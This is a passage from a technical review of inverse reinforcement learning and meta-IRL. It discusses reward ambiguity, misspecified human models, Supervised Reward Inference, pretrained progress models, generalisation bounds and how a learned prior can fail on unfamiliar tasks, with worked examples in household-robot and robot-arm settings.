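- The person wants nothing and would move this way regardless.
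- The person values each individual move for its own sake and never thinks beyond the next one.
- The person dislikes each of those moves and always picks the worst one available.

Another explanation reverses both parts of the correct one, so that the person hates the kitchen and plans as badly as possible. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would accept is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. They support this claim with examples but do not prove it.

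Demonstrations in other environments can reduce the ambiguity from reward shaping, but not the ambiguity between the planner and the reward, because a planner that ignores the reward can produce any behaviour in any environment. Reducing that ambiguity requires information other than behaviour, which can be an assumption about how people plan, as in maximum-entropy IRL, or a set of known rewards.

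### What a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the assumed planner are harmless with unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates none. The Boltzmann model assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value Q*. A learner using it still finds the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the best one. With five possible moves, choosing the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time is enough. But if people usually brake too late, the learner infers that late braking is best.

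For maximum causal entropy, Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the learner's sole error is the weight of the entropy bonus. None of the three models is guaranteed to give a correct reward if the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong, and engineers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. However, these theorems require the reward to give exactly the right optimal policies or rankings, and a small error in the discount factor may still give a nearly correct reward.

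*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the size of the error instead. In the worst case, with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the learner to infer a very wrong reward. In the paper's example, the demonstrator's probability density has an enormous spike at the observed action, but only if the true reward parameter is below 0.001. If the spike is narrow enough, it contains almost no probability, so the KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model is tiny. Yet the observed action is strong evidence for a parameter below 0.001, and a learner that does not know about the spike misses that evidence.

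Real people are unlikely to have spikes exactly where the data fall. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards with strength at least c. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where π* and θ* are the true policy and parameters, π̃ is the assumed policy, and θ̃ are the inferred parameters. Reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the bound on the typical parameter error by a factor of 10. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems.

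They also tested this on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to the players' actual behaviour, the reward error fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Large systematic biases are a problem on either view. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming Boltzmann behaviour when the demonstrator had some other bias harmed reward inference far more than the bias itself did. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward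 because they cannot see a large one further away, and the learner infers that the two are worth about the same.

### Learning the demonstrator's planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure resembles dynamic programming, to predict a demonstrator's policy from the reward. For a new task, they kept the network fixed and used gradient descent to find a reward for which it predicted the observed policy.

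One version learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. Another has no known rewards, so it first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts the planner and rewards together. Without the imitation step, this second version recovered almost none of the possible reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

The test used random 14×14 grids with seven cells that gave positive or negative reward. The simulated demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation in one of two ways, and each also had a noisy version. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned with the inferred reward, averaged over the demonstrators in each group.

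| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 75 | 85 |
| Learned, no known rewards | 87 | 86 |
| Learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Assumed optimal, exact planner | 96 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a neural network loses much more than learning biases gains. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner gave 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%. The table supports the conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. For noisy demonstrators, the exact planner's wrong assumption does far more harm than the network's inaccuracy.

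### Predicting the reward directly

Supervised Reward Inference (SRI) uses the same kind of data as the version with known rewards, but doesn't model the planner. It needs a set of training tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and some states labelled with their rewards. An encoder f turns trajectories T into a task code, and a second network g predicts the reward of a state s from the state and the code. Training minimises

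E[(g(s, f(T)) − R(s))²].

The training loop has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of training tasks.
2. For each task, pick some of its trajectories and compute the code f(T).
3. Predict the rewards of that task's labelled states.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error.

For a new task, the encoder computes the code once, and g then supplies a reward for any state. The trajectories need only contain observations, without actions. No policy runs during training, so unlike PEMIRL and SMILe, SRI can learn from recordings alone. Training a policy on the inferred reward afterwards requires a simulator or a real robot.

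Schwarzer and colleagues advise against relying on the recorded trajectories for labelled states. The network's predictions are reliable only for states similar to those that had labels. If the labels in the house cover only the routes people took, the network might by chance predict a high reward in the cellar. A policy trained to maximise predicted reward may well learn to go there and stay. The labels should cover every region that the later policy might explore, including places no competent demonstrator would go.

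### When behaviour is ambiguous

Suppose a person points towards the hall, which leads to both the kitchen and the bedroom. In the training data, half of these gestures meant the kitchen and half meant the bedroom. The kitchen's label is therefore 1 in half of these tasks and 0 in the others, so the expected squared error of predicting x is ½(x − 1)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = ½. The same holds for the bedroom, so SRI gives both rooms a reward of ½, although neither is worth ½ in any task.

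Schwarzer and colleagues prove that optimising this average reward gives the highest expected return. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, so averaging its returns over the possible tasks gives the same number as computing its return once with the average reward. For example, suppose entering the right room is worth 1, entering the wrong one is worth −1 because someone is asleep there, and waiting in the hall is worth 0.2. Both rooms then average 0, so the robot waits. A method that picked one of the two goals would send the robot into a room, for an expected return of 0.

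The argument assumes that the robot learns nothing more about the goal while it acts. If it could ask, or watch a second gesture, the average would be a poor guide, because it is the same whether each room is certainly worth ½ or one is worth 1 and the other 0. The average also ignores risk, so someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would need the whole distribution of possible rewards. The tasks' rewards must also be in comparable units. If the labels for kitchen errands were ten times as large as those for bedroom errands, the robot would go to the kitchen whenever it was in doubt.

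### The proof of optimality

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI approaches the best possible expected return as the number of training tasks grows. The proof assumes that:

- the state and action spaces are compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary coordinates), and returns are bounded;
- the network's parameters come from a compact set, and there is a common limit on how abruptly its predictions can change between nearby inputs;
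- some setting of the parameters gives the correct average reward, which must be continuous, and training finds the setting with the lowest error;
- the labelled states cover the whole state space, and new tasks and behaviour come from the same distribution as the training data.

As in the gesture example, the function with the lowest expected squared error is the average reward given the behaviour, E[R(s) | T]. As the number of tasks grows, the training error approaches the expected error for all parameter settings at once, so the trained network approaches this average at every state. The limit on abrupt changes then ensures that the largest error over all states, δ, goes to zero.

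The error must be small in every state, not just on average, because a policy could mostly visit the few states where the error is large. If no reward is off by more than δ, no policy's return is off by more than δ/(1 − γ). The best policy for the learned reward therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy for the average reward. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. The number of labelled states per task can stay fixed as long as the number of tasks keeps growing.

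The theorem does not specify how many tasks are enough, and nobody can check that a neural network has reached its lowest possible error. It also guarantees only the best decision possible given the behaviour, and that decision can still be poor if a gesture carries no information about the goal.

### Results on the grid and the robot arm

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the grid benchmark with 5,000 training tasks and 2,000 validation tasks. For all 12 demonstrators, SRI came close to the maximum and equalled or beat the planner learned from known rewards. They suggest SRI does better because it avoids the approximate planner and the search for a matching reward. But the learner sees the demonstrator's action probabilities in every cell, so this benchmark does not test inference from a few demonstrations.

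Their main experiments use a simulated robot arm from the Meta-World benchmark. In the reach task, the arm has to move to a hidden goal. In the pick-place task, it has to bring an object there. They generated behaviour that was bad in different ways:

- **Noisy:** at each step, the arm moves towards a random place with some fixed probability, and otherwise towards the goal.
- **Displaced:** the arm moves straight to a wrong position, which in the extreme case is a mirror image of the goal.
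- **Circling:** the arm draws a circle around the mirror image of the goal.
- **Gesture:** in a pick-place task, the arm reaches towards the goal but never touches the object.

SRI had 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 labelled states. The score is 1 minus the remaining distance to the goal as a fraction of the initial distance, averaged over the episode, so a policy that starts away from the goal cannot score 1. The baselines were behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL, each trained on the new task alone.

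| Task and behaviour | SRI | Training on the true reward | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, circling | 0.93 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
| Pick-place, circling | 0.78 | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Pick-place, gesture | 0.82 | 0.90 | about 0 |

The baselines could not have succeeded, since a circle around the wrong place gives no evidence that the goal is on the other side. SRI learns this from the labels of other tasks. The comparison therefore shows that labels can correct a systematic error, but not that SRI is better than another method with access to related tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues did not test any meta-IRL method. PEMIRL would presumably learn a reward for the mirrored position, because it has no labels to correct the error.

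The number of demonstrations also varied. SRI had 100 gestures per task, ten circling demonstrations or one displaced demonstration. In a separate reach test where 87% of steps were random, it did well with one demonstration but considerably better with more.

### How many labels it takes

The next table shows how SRI's score on circling demonstrations depends on the training data.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick-place |
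|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Adding tasks helped SRI more than adding labels per task. SRI did better with 320 tasks and 320,000 labels in total than with 80 tasks and 800,000 labels. On pick-place, the 320,000 labels gave about the same performance as 12.8 million.

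Pick-place is difficult because its reward has small terms that guide the grasp and a large bonus for success. The network tended to fit the bonus well and the small terms poorly, and policies trained on the result often failed to grasp the object. The theorem also requires the true reward to be continuous, which it is not, because the bonus appears abruptly when the object arrives.

Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the goal's coordinates instead of a reward. With only 80 tasks and one goal label for each, it scored 0.93 on reach and 0.76 on pick-place. Predicting the goal takes much less work when a position fully describes the task and a controller for reaching any position already exists, as in Meta-World. A reward is still more useful when the dynamics change.

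### Are the labels worth their cost?

SRI requires someone to specify the reward of every training task, which IRL was meant to avoid. This is easy in a simulator, and the simulated experiments with MandRIL, AIRL and PEMIRL had true rewards that could have been used as labels. In the Arctic shipping study, nobody knows the captains' rewards, so SRI could not be trained. Meta-IRL can use recordings of the captains' behaviour, but it has to assume that they steer sensibly.

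A household is an intermediate case. Its old recordings have no labels, but the owner could ask people to steer the robot on assigned errands, so that the goal of each is known. Someone would still have to score many states, including bad ones such as the robot stuck against a door frame. Schwarzer and colleagues leave estimating these scores from occasional ratings, comparisons or facial expressions to future work. SRI also assumes that new demonstrators behave like those in the training data, so its corrections can be wrong when the demonstrator changes.

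Labels help little if demonstrators are nearly competent, but they are worth collecting when people make large, consistent errors or communicate by gestures that do not perform the task.

### Pretrained models that read demonstrations

Large pretrained models could reduce the effort needed for a new task, because they have already learned from many robots and tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Yuheng* that most pretrained reward models for robots take the task from a written instruction. An instruction such as "close the drawer" gives the final goal but not how much credit each stage deserves. Some recent models therefore also take a demonstration as input, and estimate how much of the task is complete.

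In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to compare a single image with a demonstration, which is either a series of pictures or a list of written steps, each marked with its progress. On tasks outside the training set, the model's normalised error was 13.8 with pictures and 21.2 with text, so the pictures seem to contain information that the written steps leave out. The error rose from 10.3 to 15.2 when the image and the demonstration came from different cameras. The model can also answer that an image does not fit the demonstration, but it did so wrongly in 11.7% of cases when the cameras differed.

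Yuheng takes an instruction and several key images from one demonstration, each with a progress value pᵢ. It estimates the probability πᵢ that the current image matches key image i, and outputs the weighted average Σ πᵢpᵢ. If the key images represent 0%, 40% and 100% progress, and their probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the estimate is 42%. The model needs no retraining for a new task, and the demonstration can be a video of a human hand.

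Like SRI, Yuheng learned from labelled behaviour that includes failures, but AI models wrote its labels. It trained on 16,321 trajectories, whereas an earlier model, Robometer, used more than a million. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, on which the larger version of Yuheng did better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and all the earlier open models they tested. But Yuheng needs a reference demonstration that shows steady progress to a successful end, so it could not use a pointing gesture or a circle around the wrong place.

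## When the new task is unlike the training tasks

The standard assumption is that new tasks come from the training distribution. This may fail if, for example, a family trains its robot on trips to the kitchen and the bedroom, then sends it to the cellar, moves to another house, or lets a visitor steer. The outcome then depends on which part of what the method learned is now wrong and whether the method can correct it.

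### Six kinds of difference

The table below groups the differences between the training tasks and the new task by what has changed and lists the experiments on meta-IRL and related few-shot methods that come closest to testing each one.

| What is new | Example in the house | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of known elements | Taking a familiar cup to a familiar room, for the first time | MandRIL with familiar sprites and houses |
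| Objects or scenes | The family moves | MandRIL with unfamiliar sprites and houses |
| Goal beyond the training range | A trip to the cellar, when all earlier errands ended upstairs | Meta-AIRL on an aggressive driving style |
| Dynamics, with the same goal | A jammed wheel | PEMIRL with a moved barrier or a disabled ant |
| Kind of reward | Following a person instead of going to a place | MPG on new robot-arm tasks |
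| Demonstrator | A visitor who steers badly in a different way | None |

Many of the other experiments use test tasks that hardly differ from the training tasks. SMILe's test speeds lie between its training speeds, and PEMIRL's test goals are in the same small maze as its training goals. Chen and colleagues, in their work on large populations, also reuse the training preferences and assume that the dynamics never change.

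The last four rows of the table rest on little evidence. The aggressive driving style goes beyond both training styles, but it is a single task. PEMIRL's tests of new dynamics used one altered maze and one altered ant. MPG learned quite different jobs, such as pulling a lever, but Liu and Zhang trained it at length on each one. Their experiment shows that related tasks can speed up learning, but not that a finished meta-learner can infer an unfamiliar kind of reward.

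In the Arctic shipping study, the test ships came from the same traffic as the training ships. None of the experiments trained on one group of people and tested on another with different habits. Single-task studies suggest that such a difference could matter a lot, since a wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a very wrong reward.

### When a prior does more harm than good

The earlier one-weight example shows how unusual a task can be before the learner would do better to ignore the old tasks. Suppose the prior has variance τ², each observation has noise variance σ², and the true weight is at distance d from the prior mean. The average of n observations has variance V = σ²/n. The shrinkage estimate is ω times this average plus (1 − ω) times the prior mean, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

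The estimate has two sources of error. The noise contributes ω²V, which is less than V because shrinkage dampens it. The pull towards the wrong mean contributes (1 − ω)²d². Without the prior, the expected squared error is V, so the prior helps if

ω²V + (1 − ω)²d² < V.

Moving ω²V to the right and dividing by (1 − ω)² gives d² < V(1 + ω)/(1 − ω). Substituting for ω turns this into

d² < 2τ² + σ²/n.

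With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the limit on d is about 2.45 for one observation and 1.48 for 20, and it approaches √2, or about 1.41, as the number of observations grows. The table gives the expected squared error for tasks at different distances from the prior mean.

| Distance d | One observation | 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10.40 | 0.58 |
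| *Any distance, without the prior* | 4.00 | 0.20 |

At a distance of 2, the prior helps with one observation, makes no difference with two, and does harm with three or more. At a distance of 4, it does the most harm when data are scarce, adding 6.4 to the squared error after one observation but only 0.38 after 20.

A prior can also hurt on tasks that come from the training distribution. If the weights follow the prior, about 1.4% of tasks lie beyond the limit for one observation and 14% lie beyond the limit for 20. The prior still helps on average in both cases.

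The limit also depends on how varied the training tasks were. If they were so similar that the learner estimated τ² as 0.1, the limit for 20 observations would fall from 1.48 to 0.63. A narrow training set therefore produces a prior that is more likely to be wrong about a new task and harder to correct with observations from it.

This assumes that the prior's influence fades as demonstrations accumulate, which does not happen with Gleave and Habryka's averaged gradient. In the example, ω would stay at 0.2 for any n, and the condition would become d² < 6/n. With 20 observations, the limit on d would be 0.55, and a task at distance 2 would have an expected squared error of 2.57, about 13 times the error without the prior.

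A real reward has many weights, and the learned prior can be right about some and wrong about others. If the errors are independent, the condition applies to each weight separately. In a new house with washable rugs, the learned penalty for going near children would still help, but the learned penalty for crossing rugs might send the robot on pointless detours. The calculation also treats all errors in a weight alike, although many would not change the robot's route.

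### Sprites that MandRIL had never seen

Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL on tasks built from five randomly chosen sprites that had not appeared in meta-training. The test was otherwise the same as with familiar sprites.

MandRIL again beat all the other methods when demonstrations were few, and training from scratch again needed 20 or more to catch up. So the learned starting point helped with more than recognising particular buildings and characters.

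The new tasks still resembled the old ones. Each had one goal and two obstacles, and the penalties for obstacles, grass and dirt were unchanged. A network could therefore reuse what it had learned about terrain and only had to work out which of three unfamiliar pictures was the goal. The test did not include a demonstrator who preferred grass to dirt, the case in which the starting point would be most misleading.

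Five sprites are also a small sample. They can form only ten groups of three, or 30 tasks counting the choice of goal sprite. If the evaluation used 32 tasks, as in the rest of the experiment, at least two had the same goal and obstacles and differed only in their maps.

### Houses that MandRIL had never seen

Of the tasks in simulated houses, 173 took place in houses outside the training set. The table compares the success rates on these tasks, in percent, with those on new tasks in familiar houses.

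| Method | PICK, familiar | PICK, unfamiliar | NAV, familiar | NAV, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 48.1 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| IRL after average-gradient pre-training | 37.3 | 38.3 | 83.7 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 56.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| *MandRIL's lead over IRL from scratch* | 9.9 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

MandRIL and IRL from scratch both have higher success rates in the unfamiliar houses. IRL from scratch improves by 5.7 points on PICK and 2.0 on NAV. Since it doesn't learn from the training houses, the tasks in the unfamiliar houses must be easier. MandRIL's lead over this baseline is therefore a better measure of the effect of the new scene than its success rate, and that lead is smaller in the unfamiliar houses on both kinds of task.

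Even this decline is uncertain. The drop in the PICK lead from 9.9 to 8.2 points is about one task, since the other methods' overall success rates imply that about 55 of the 173 tasks were PICK tasks. MandRIL also eliminates nearly the same share of the baseline's PICK failures in both settings, 17% in familiar houses and 16% in unfamiliar ones. On NAV, the share falls from 23% to 11%, but the baseline had few failures there.

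Ordinary pre-training did not adapt as well. On PICK, its deficit relative to training from scratch nearly doubled, to 9.8 points.

The move to a new house was a fairly easy test of the reward network, because its input consists of object labels and a vase has the same label in any house. The planner also has an exact floor plan of the new house. A robot that had to recognise unfamiliar furniture from camera images and find its own way around would face a larger change.

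### Can more data correct a wrong prior?

The methods differ in what they can still change on a new task. None of the experiments compares how well the methods recover from a misleading prior, so most of this section is inferred from how they work.

A learned starting point has less influence the longer gradient descent runs. In the one-weight example with a single observation, going from one step to five raises the implied prior variance from 1 to 8.2. The starting point is then better than no prior for tasks up to 4.5 away from it, compared with 2.45 after one step. But the extra steps also increase the error on ordinary tasks. If the weights really have variance 1, the expected squared error rises from 0.8 to 1.9. An engineer who expects unusual tasks could accept this larger error and take more steps.

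However, extra steps correct only what the demonstrations contain information about. In the example with dirt tiles and a building, no number of steps changed the sum of the two weights. Similarly, a wrong assumption about a room that neither the demonstrator nor the learner's policy visits can remain even if the learner fits the demonstrations perfectly.

PEMIRL takes no gradient steps on the new task. Suppose it learned from trips to the kitchen and the bedroom, and someone then demonstrates a trip to the cellar. The inference network still outputs a code, but nothing in training would have taught the reward network to give the cellar a high reward for any code. Ten more demonstrations would not help, because both networks are fixed. SMILe's encoder and policy have the same limitation. A fixed encoder may interpolate between training goals, but there is no reason to expect it to work far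 outside their range.

This limitation matters only for some kinds of difference. In PEMIRL's maze with the moved barrier, the goals were still of a familiar kind, so the code could remain correct and only the policy was out of date.

An engineer could make PEMIRL more flexible by searching for the code that makes the demonstrations most probable, instead of using the one the inference network outputs. If no code fits the demonstrations, the reward network would have to change. Ordinary AIRL could train it further, though Yu and colleagues did not train it to be a good starting point.

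Methods that learn from labelled rewards have a different weakness. In the robot-arm experiments by Schwarzer and colleagues, gaps in the reward labels sometimes led to false peaks in the inferred reward. An imitation learner's policy could be kept close to the demonstrations, but this makes no sense if the demonstrator is pointing at or circling the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled states instead, or letting it explore and then labelling the states it reaches. The second option needs someone who knows the reward, so it would be easier during training than on an unfamiliar task.

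MPG keeps training on the new task, so demonstrations of that task can gradually outweigh the data from the training tasks. With 200 demonstrations, its lead over simpler methods shrank, but it did not fall behind them, as one would hope if the prior matters less as demonstrations accumulate.

### Training on varied environments

Research on meta-reinforcement learning has tested new rewards and new environments more systematically. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025), for instance, evaluates its policies on a task distribution entirely different from the training distribution. Results from this field carry over only partly to meta-inverse reinforcement learning, because its agents see rewards as they act and do not have to infer them from demonstrations.

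Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, varied rewards and environments separately on a grid where the agent has to find the most rewarding cell and stay there. Shuffling the cells creates a new environment, and changing their values creates a new reward. The agent has six episodes to adapt. On a 9×9 grid, training on more environments or more rewards improved performance on new tasks, but closing the performance gap between training and test tasks required a varied mixture of both.

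They compared meta-reinforcement learning with behaviour foundation models, which learn policies for many possible rewards without seeing any reward labels. These models represent a reward as φ(s) · z, where φ(s) is a learned list of features of state s and z is a task code. For a new task, they find the code by least squares, choosing the z that minimises

Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ) · z)²

over states sᵢ with known rewards rᵢ. This is a version of the search for a better code described above. It can represent any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, including rewards unlike those in training, but no number of labels will produce a reward that the features cannot express. The models adapted to new rewards as long as the environment stayed the same, and failed when they had to learn from several environments at once.

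Grigsby and colleagues corrected much of this failure by adding a second code that describes the current dynamics. A network infers this code from recent experience. They also tested this method on a simulated humanoid robot that had to reproduce recorded movements under different wind and gravity. The table gives the error in joint positions, so lower is better.

| Training | Dynamics inside the training distribution | Dynamics outside it |
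|---|---|---|
| Without changes in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| With changes | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| With changes and a code for the dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Outside the training distribution, varied training reduces the error by 22%, and the code reduces the remaining error by another 4%, so most of the robustness comes from the variety of the training data. Within the training distribution, the code reduces the error by 8%. It is therefore about half as useful on unfamiliar dynamics, which is consistent with the argument about fixed encoders.

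This supports the objection that, in PEMIRL's experiments, an imitation policy might also have coped with a moved barrier if the barrier had moved during training. It also suggests improving meta-IRL by varying the dynamics as well as the goals, which is easy at least in simulation. But in the humanoid experiment, the robot trained on varied conditions without a code for the dynamics did worse inside the training distribution than the one trained without variation.

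### A bound based on the experts' behaviour

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the error for an arbitrary new task. They infer a cost function as well as a reward, because an expert may maximise reward while keeping some cost, such as the risk of collisions, within a limit. Their method learns a starting point for each function. It then adapts the reward by a gradient step, as in MandRIL, and adapts the cost with a penalty on its distance from the starting point.

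The bound depends on how differently the experts behave in different tasks. Let μᵢ(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the expert in task i spends on the state-action pair (s, a). The distance between two tasks is

d(μᵢ, μⱼ) = Σ |μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)|,

with an integral instead of the sum for continuous states. It is 0 if the experts behave identically and 2 if they have no state-action pair in common. Liu and Zhu compare behaviour and not rewards because different rewards can define the same task.

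With m training tasks, and with μ̄ as the average of the μᵢ, the bound for a new task is

excess loss ≤ ε + O((1/m) Σᵢ d(μᵢ, μ_new) + d(μ̄, μ_new)).

The excess loss measures how much worse the adapted model fits the new expert's behaviour than the best possible model would, and ε measures how far meta-training fell short of its optimum. If the reward and cost functions are linear, a similar bound holds for the difference in return between the learned policy and the expert.

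The theorem assumes that all tasks have the same states, actions, dynamics and starting distribution. It therefore covers new goals in the same house but not a new house or a jammed wheel. The reward and cost models must also be bounded and smooth, with limits on their derivatives up to the fourth order. The constants omitted from the O notation depend on these limits.

The bound is also weak for varied training sets, because it depends on the distance to all the training tasks rather than to the nearest one. Suppose there are 20 training errands whose routes have no state-action pairs in common. If the new errand is identical to one of them, its distance is 0 from that errand and 2 from the other 19, so the average is 1.9. Its distance from μ̄ is also 1.9, for a total of 3.8. If the new errand shares no state-action pairs with any of the 20, both distances are 2 and the total is 4. The bound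 is almost the same for a task that was in the training set and for a completely new one. It is informative only if the training tasks resemble each other and the new task resembles them.

In practice, the method did much better than the bound might suggest. Liu and Zhu trained it on 50 navigation tasks for a physical drone and tested it on ten others, each with one demonstration and new goal and obstacle positions. The drone reached its goal without a collision in 96% of cases. The same approach without earlier tasks succeeded in 62%, and a version with simple pre-training in 71%, so pre-training helped here, unlike in MandRIL's experiments. A MAML method that learned only a reward succeeded in 45%. These tests compare methods on one set of new tasks, so they don't directly test the bound, which would require measuring how the error grows as new tasks become less similar to the old ones.

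### A bound that allows new dynamics

Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, allows the dynamics and starting states to change as well as the reward. The analysis again concerns agents that observe rewards, and it assumes finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. It bounds the difference between the average return on the training tasks and on the new ones. One of the terms in the bound is

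√(2D) / (1 − γ),

where D is the KL divergence of the training distribution from the new distribution. Liu shows that D is at most the sum of three parts, which come from differences in the starting states, the dynamics and the rewards. Collecting more tasks from the old distribution does not reduce this term.

Returns in this setting cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is trivially true once D reaches 1/2. If three quarters of the training errands go to the kitchen and the rest to the bedroom, and the new household reverses those proportions, D is 0.55, even though a robot that has learned both errands well should have no trouble with the new mixture.

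D is infinite if the training set includes an errand that the new household never needs. Liu therefore derives a separate bound for learners that train on a broad set of tasks and later face only some of them. Under this bound, adding training tasks that are only weakly related to the later ones helps little. MPG's results are consistent with this, since performance on block stacking stopped improving after four related tasks.

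Neither bound gives a number that a household could use, but both show how the new task would have to resemble the training tasks. Proofs about adapting safely to new tasks often don't address this similarity. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), for example, leaves distribution shift to future work.

### Noticing a mismatch

If a robot could recognise an unfamiliar task, it could take more gradient steps, ask for more demonstrations, or ignore the prior. None of the experiments above tests a way to recognise unfamiliar tasks in meta-IRL, but the Gaussian example shows how it could work and why it is difficult.

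If the new task comes from the prior, the average of n observations has variance τ² + σ²/n around the prior mean. An average that is unusually far from that mean, given this variance, is a warning that the prior may not fit the task. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, a test with a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary tasks raises the alarm when the average is more than 4.38 from the prior mean for one observation, or more than 2.15 for 20. If the true weight is 4 from the prior mean, where the prior does serious harm, the test almost always detects the mismatch with 20 observations. With one observation, when a wrong prior does the most damage, it detects the mismatch only 42% of the time.

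For real demonstrations, one could compare the learned starting point with training from scratch by adapting each to one demonstration and checking which resulting reward makes a second demonstration more probable. In the example with dirt tiles, the reward from the learned start gives the route with less dirt a probability of 0.25, and the reward trained from scratch gives it 0.62. If the demonstrator takes that route, the evidence favours training from scratch by a factor of about 2.5. But a demonstrator who fits the learned reward perfectly would still take this route a quarter of the time, so a single choice is weak evidence.

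Liu and Zhu's distance is another candidate, but it requires knowing how often the new expert visits every state-action pair. In a house with 100 cells and five actions, one 14-step path covers at most 14 of the 500 pairs. Even two demonstrations of the same errand might share few pairs and so look like different tasks.

The confidence of PEMIRL's inference network may not be a reliable warning that a task is unfamiliar. The network trains on the policy's own runs, which all come from codes for familiar tasks, so it isn't trained to give low confidence for an unfamiliar demonstration. A better check might be to compute how probable the demonstrated actions are under the policy for the inferred code. For example, a trip to the cellar would be improbable under both the kitchen code and the bedroom code.

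No such check can detect a change of demonstrator if the behaviour looks familiar. In one experiment by Schwarzer and colleagues, every demonstrator circles a point opposite the goal, and the network learns to place the reward opposite the point being circled. A new demonstrator who circled the goal itself would produce the same kind of trajectory as those in training, so the network would put the reward on the wrong side.
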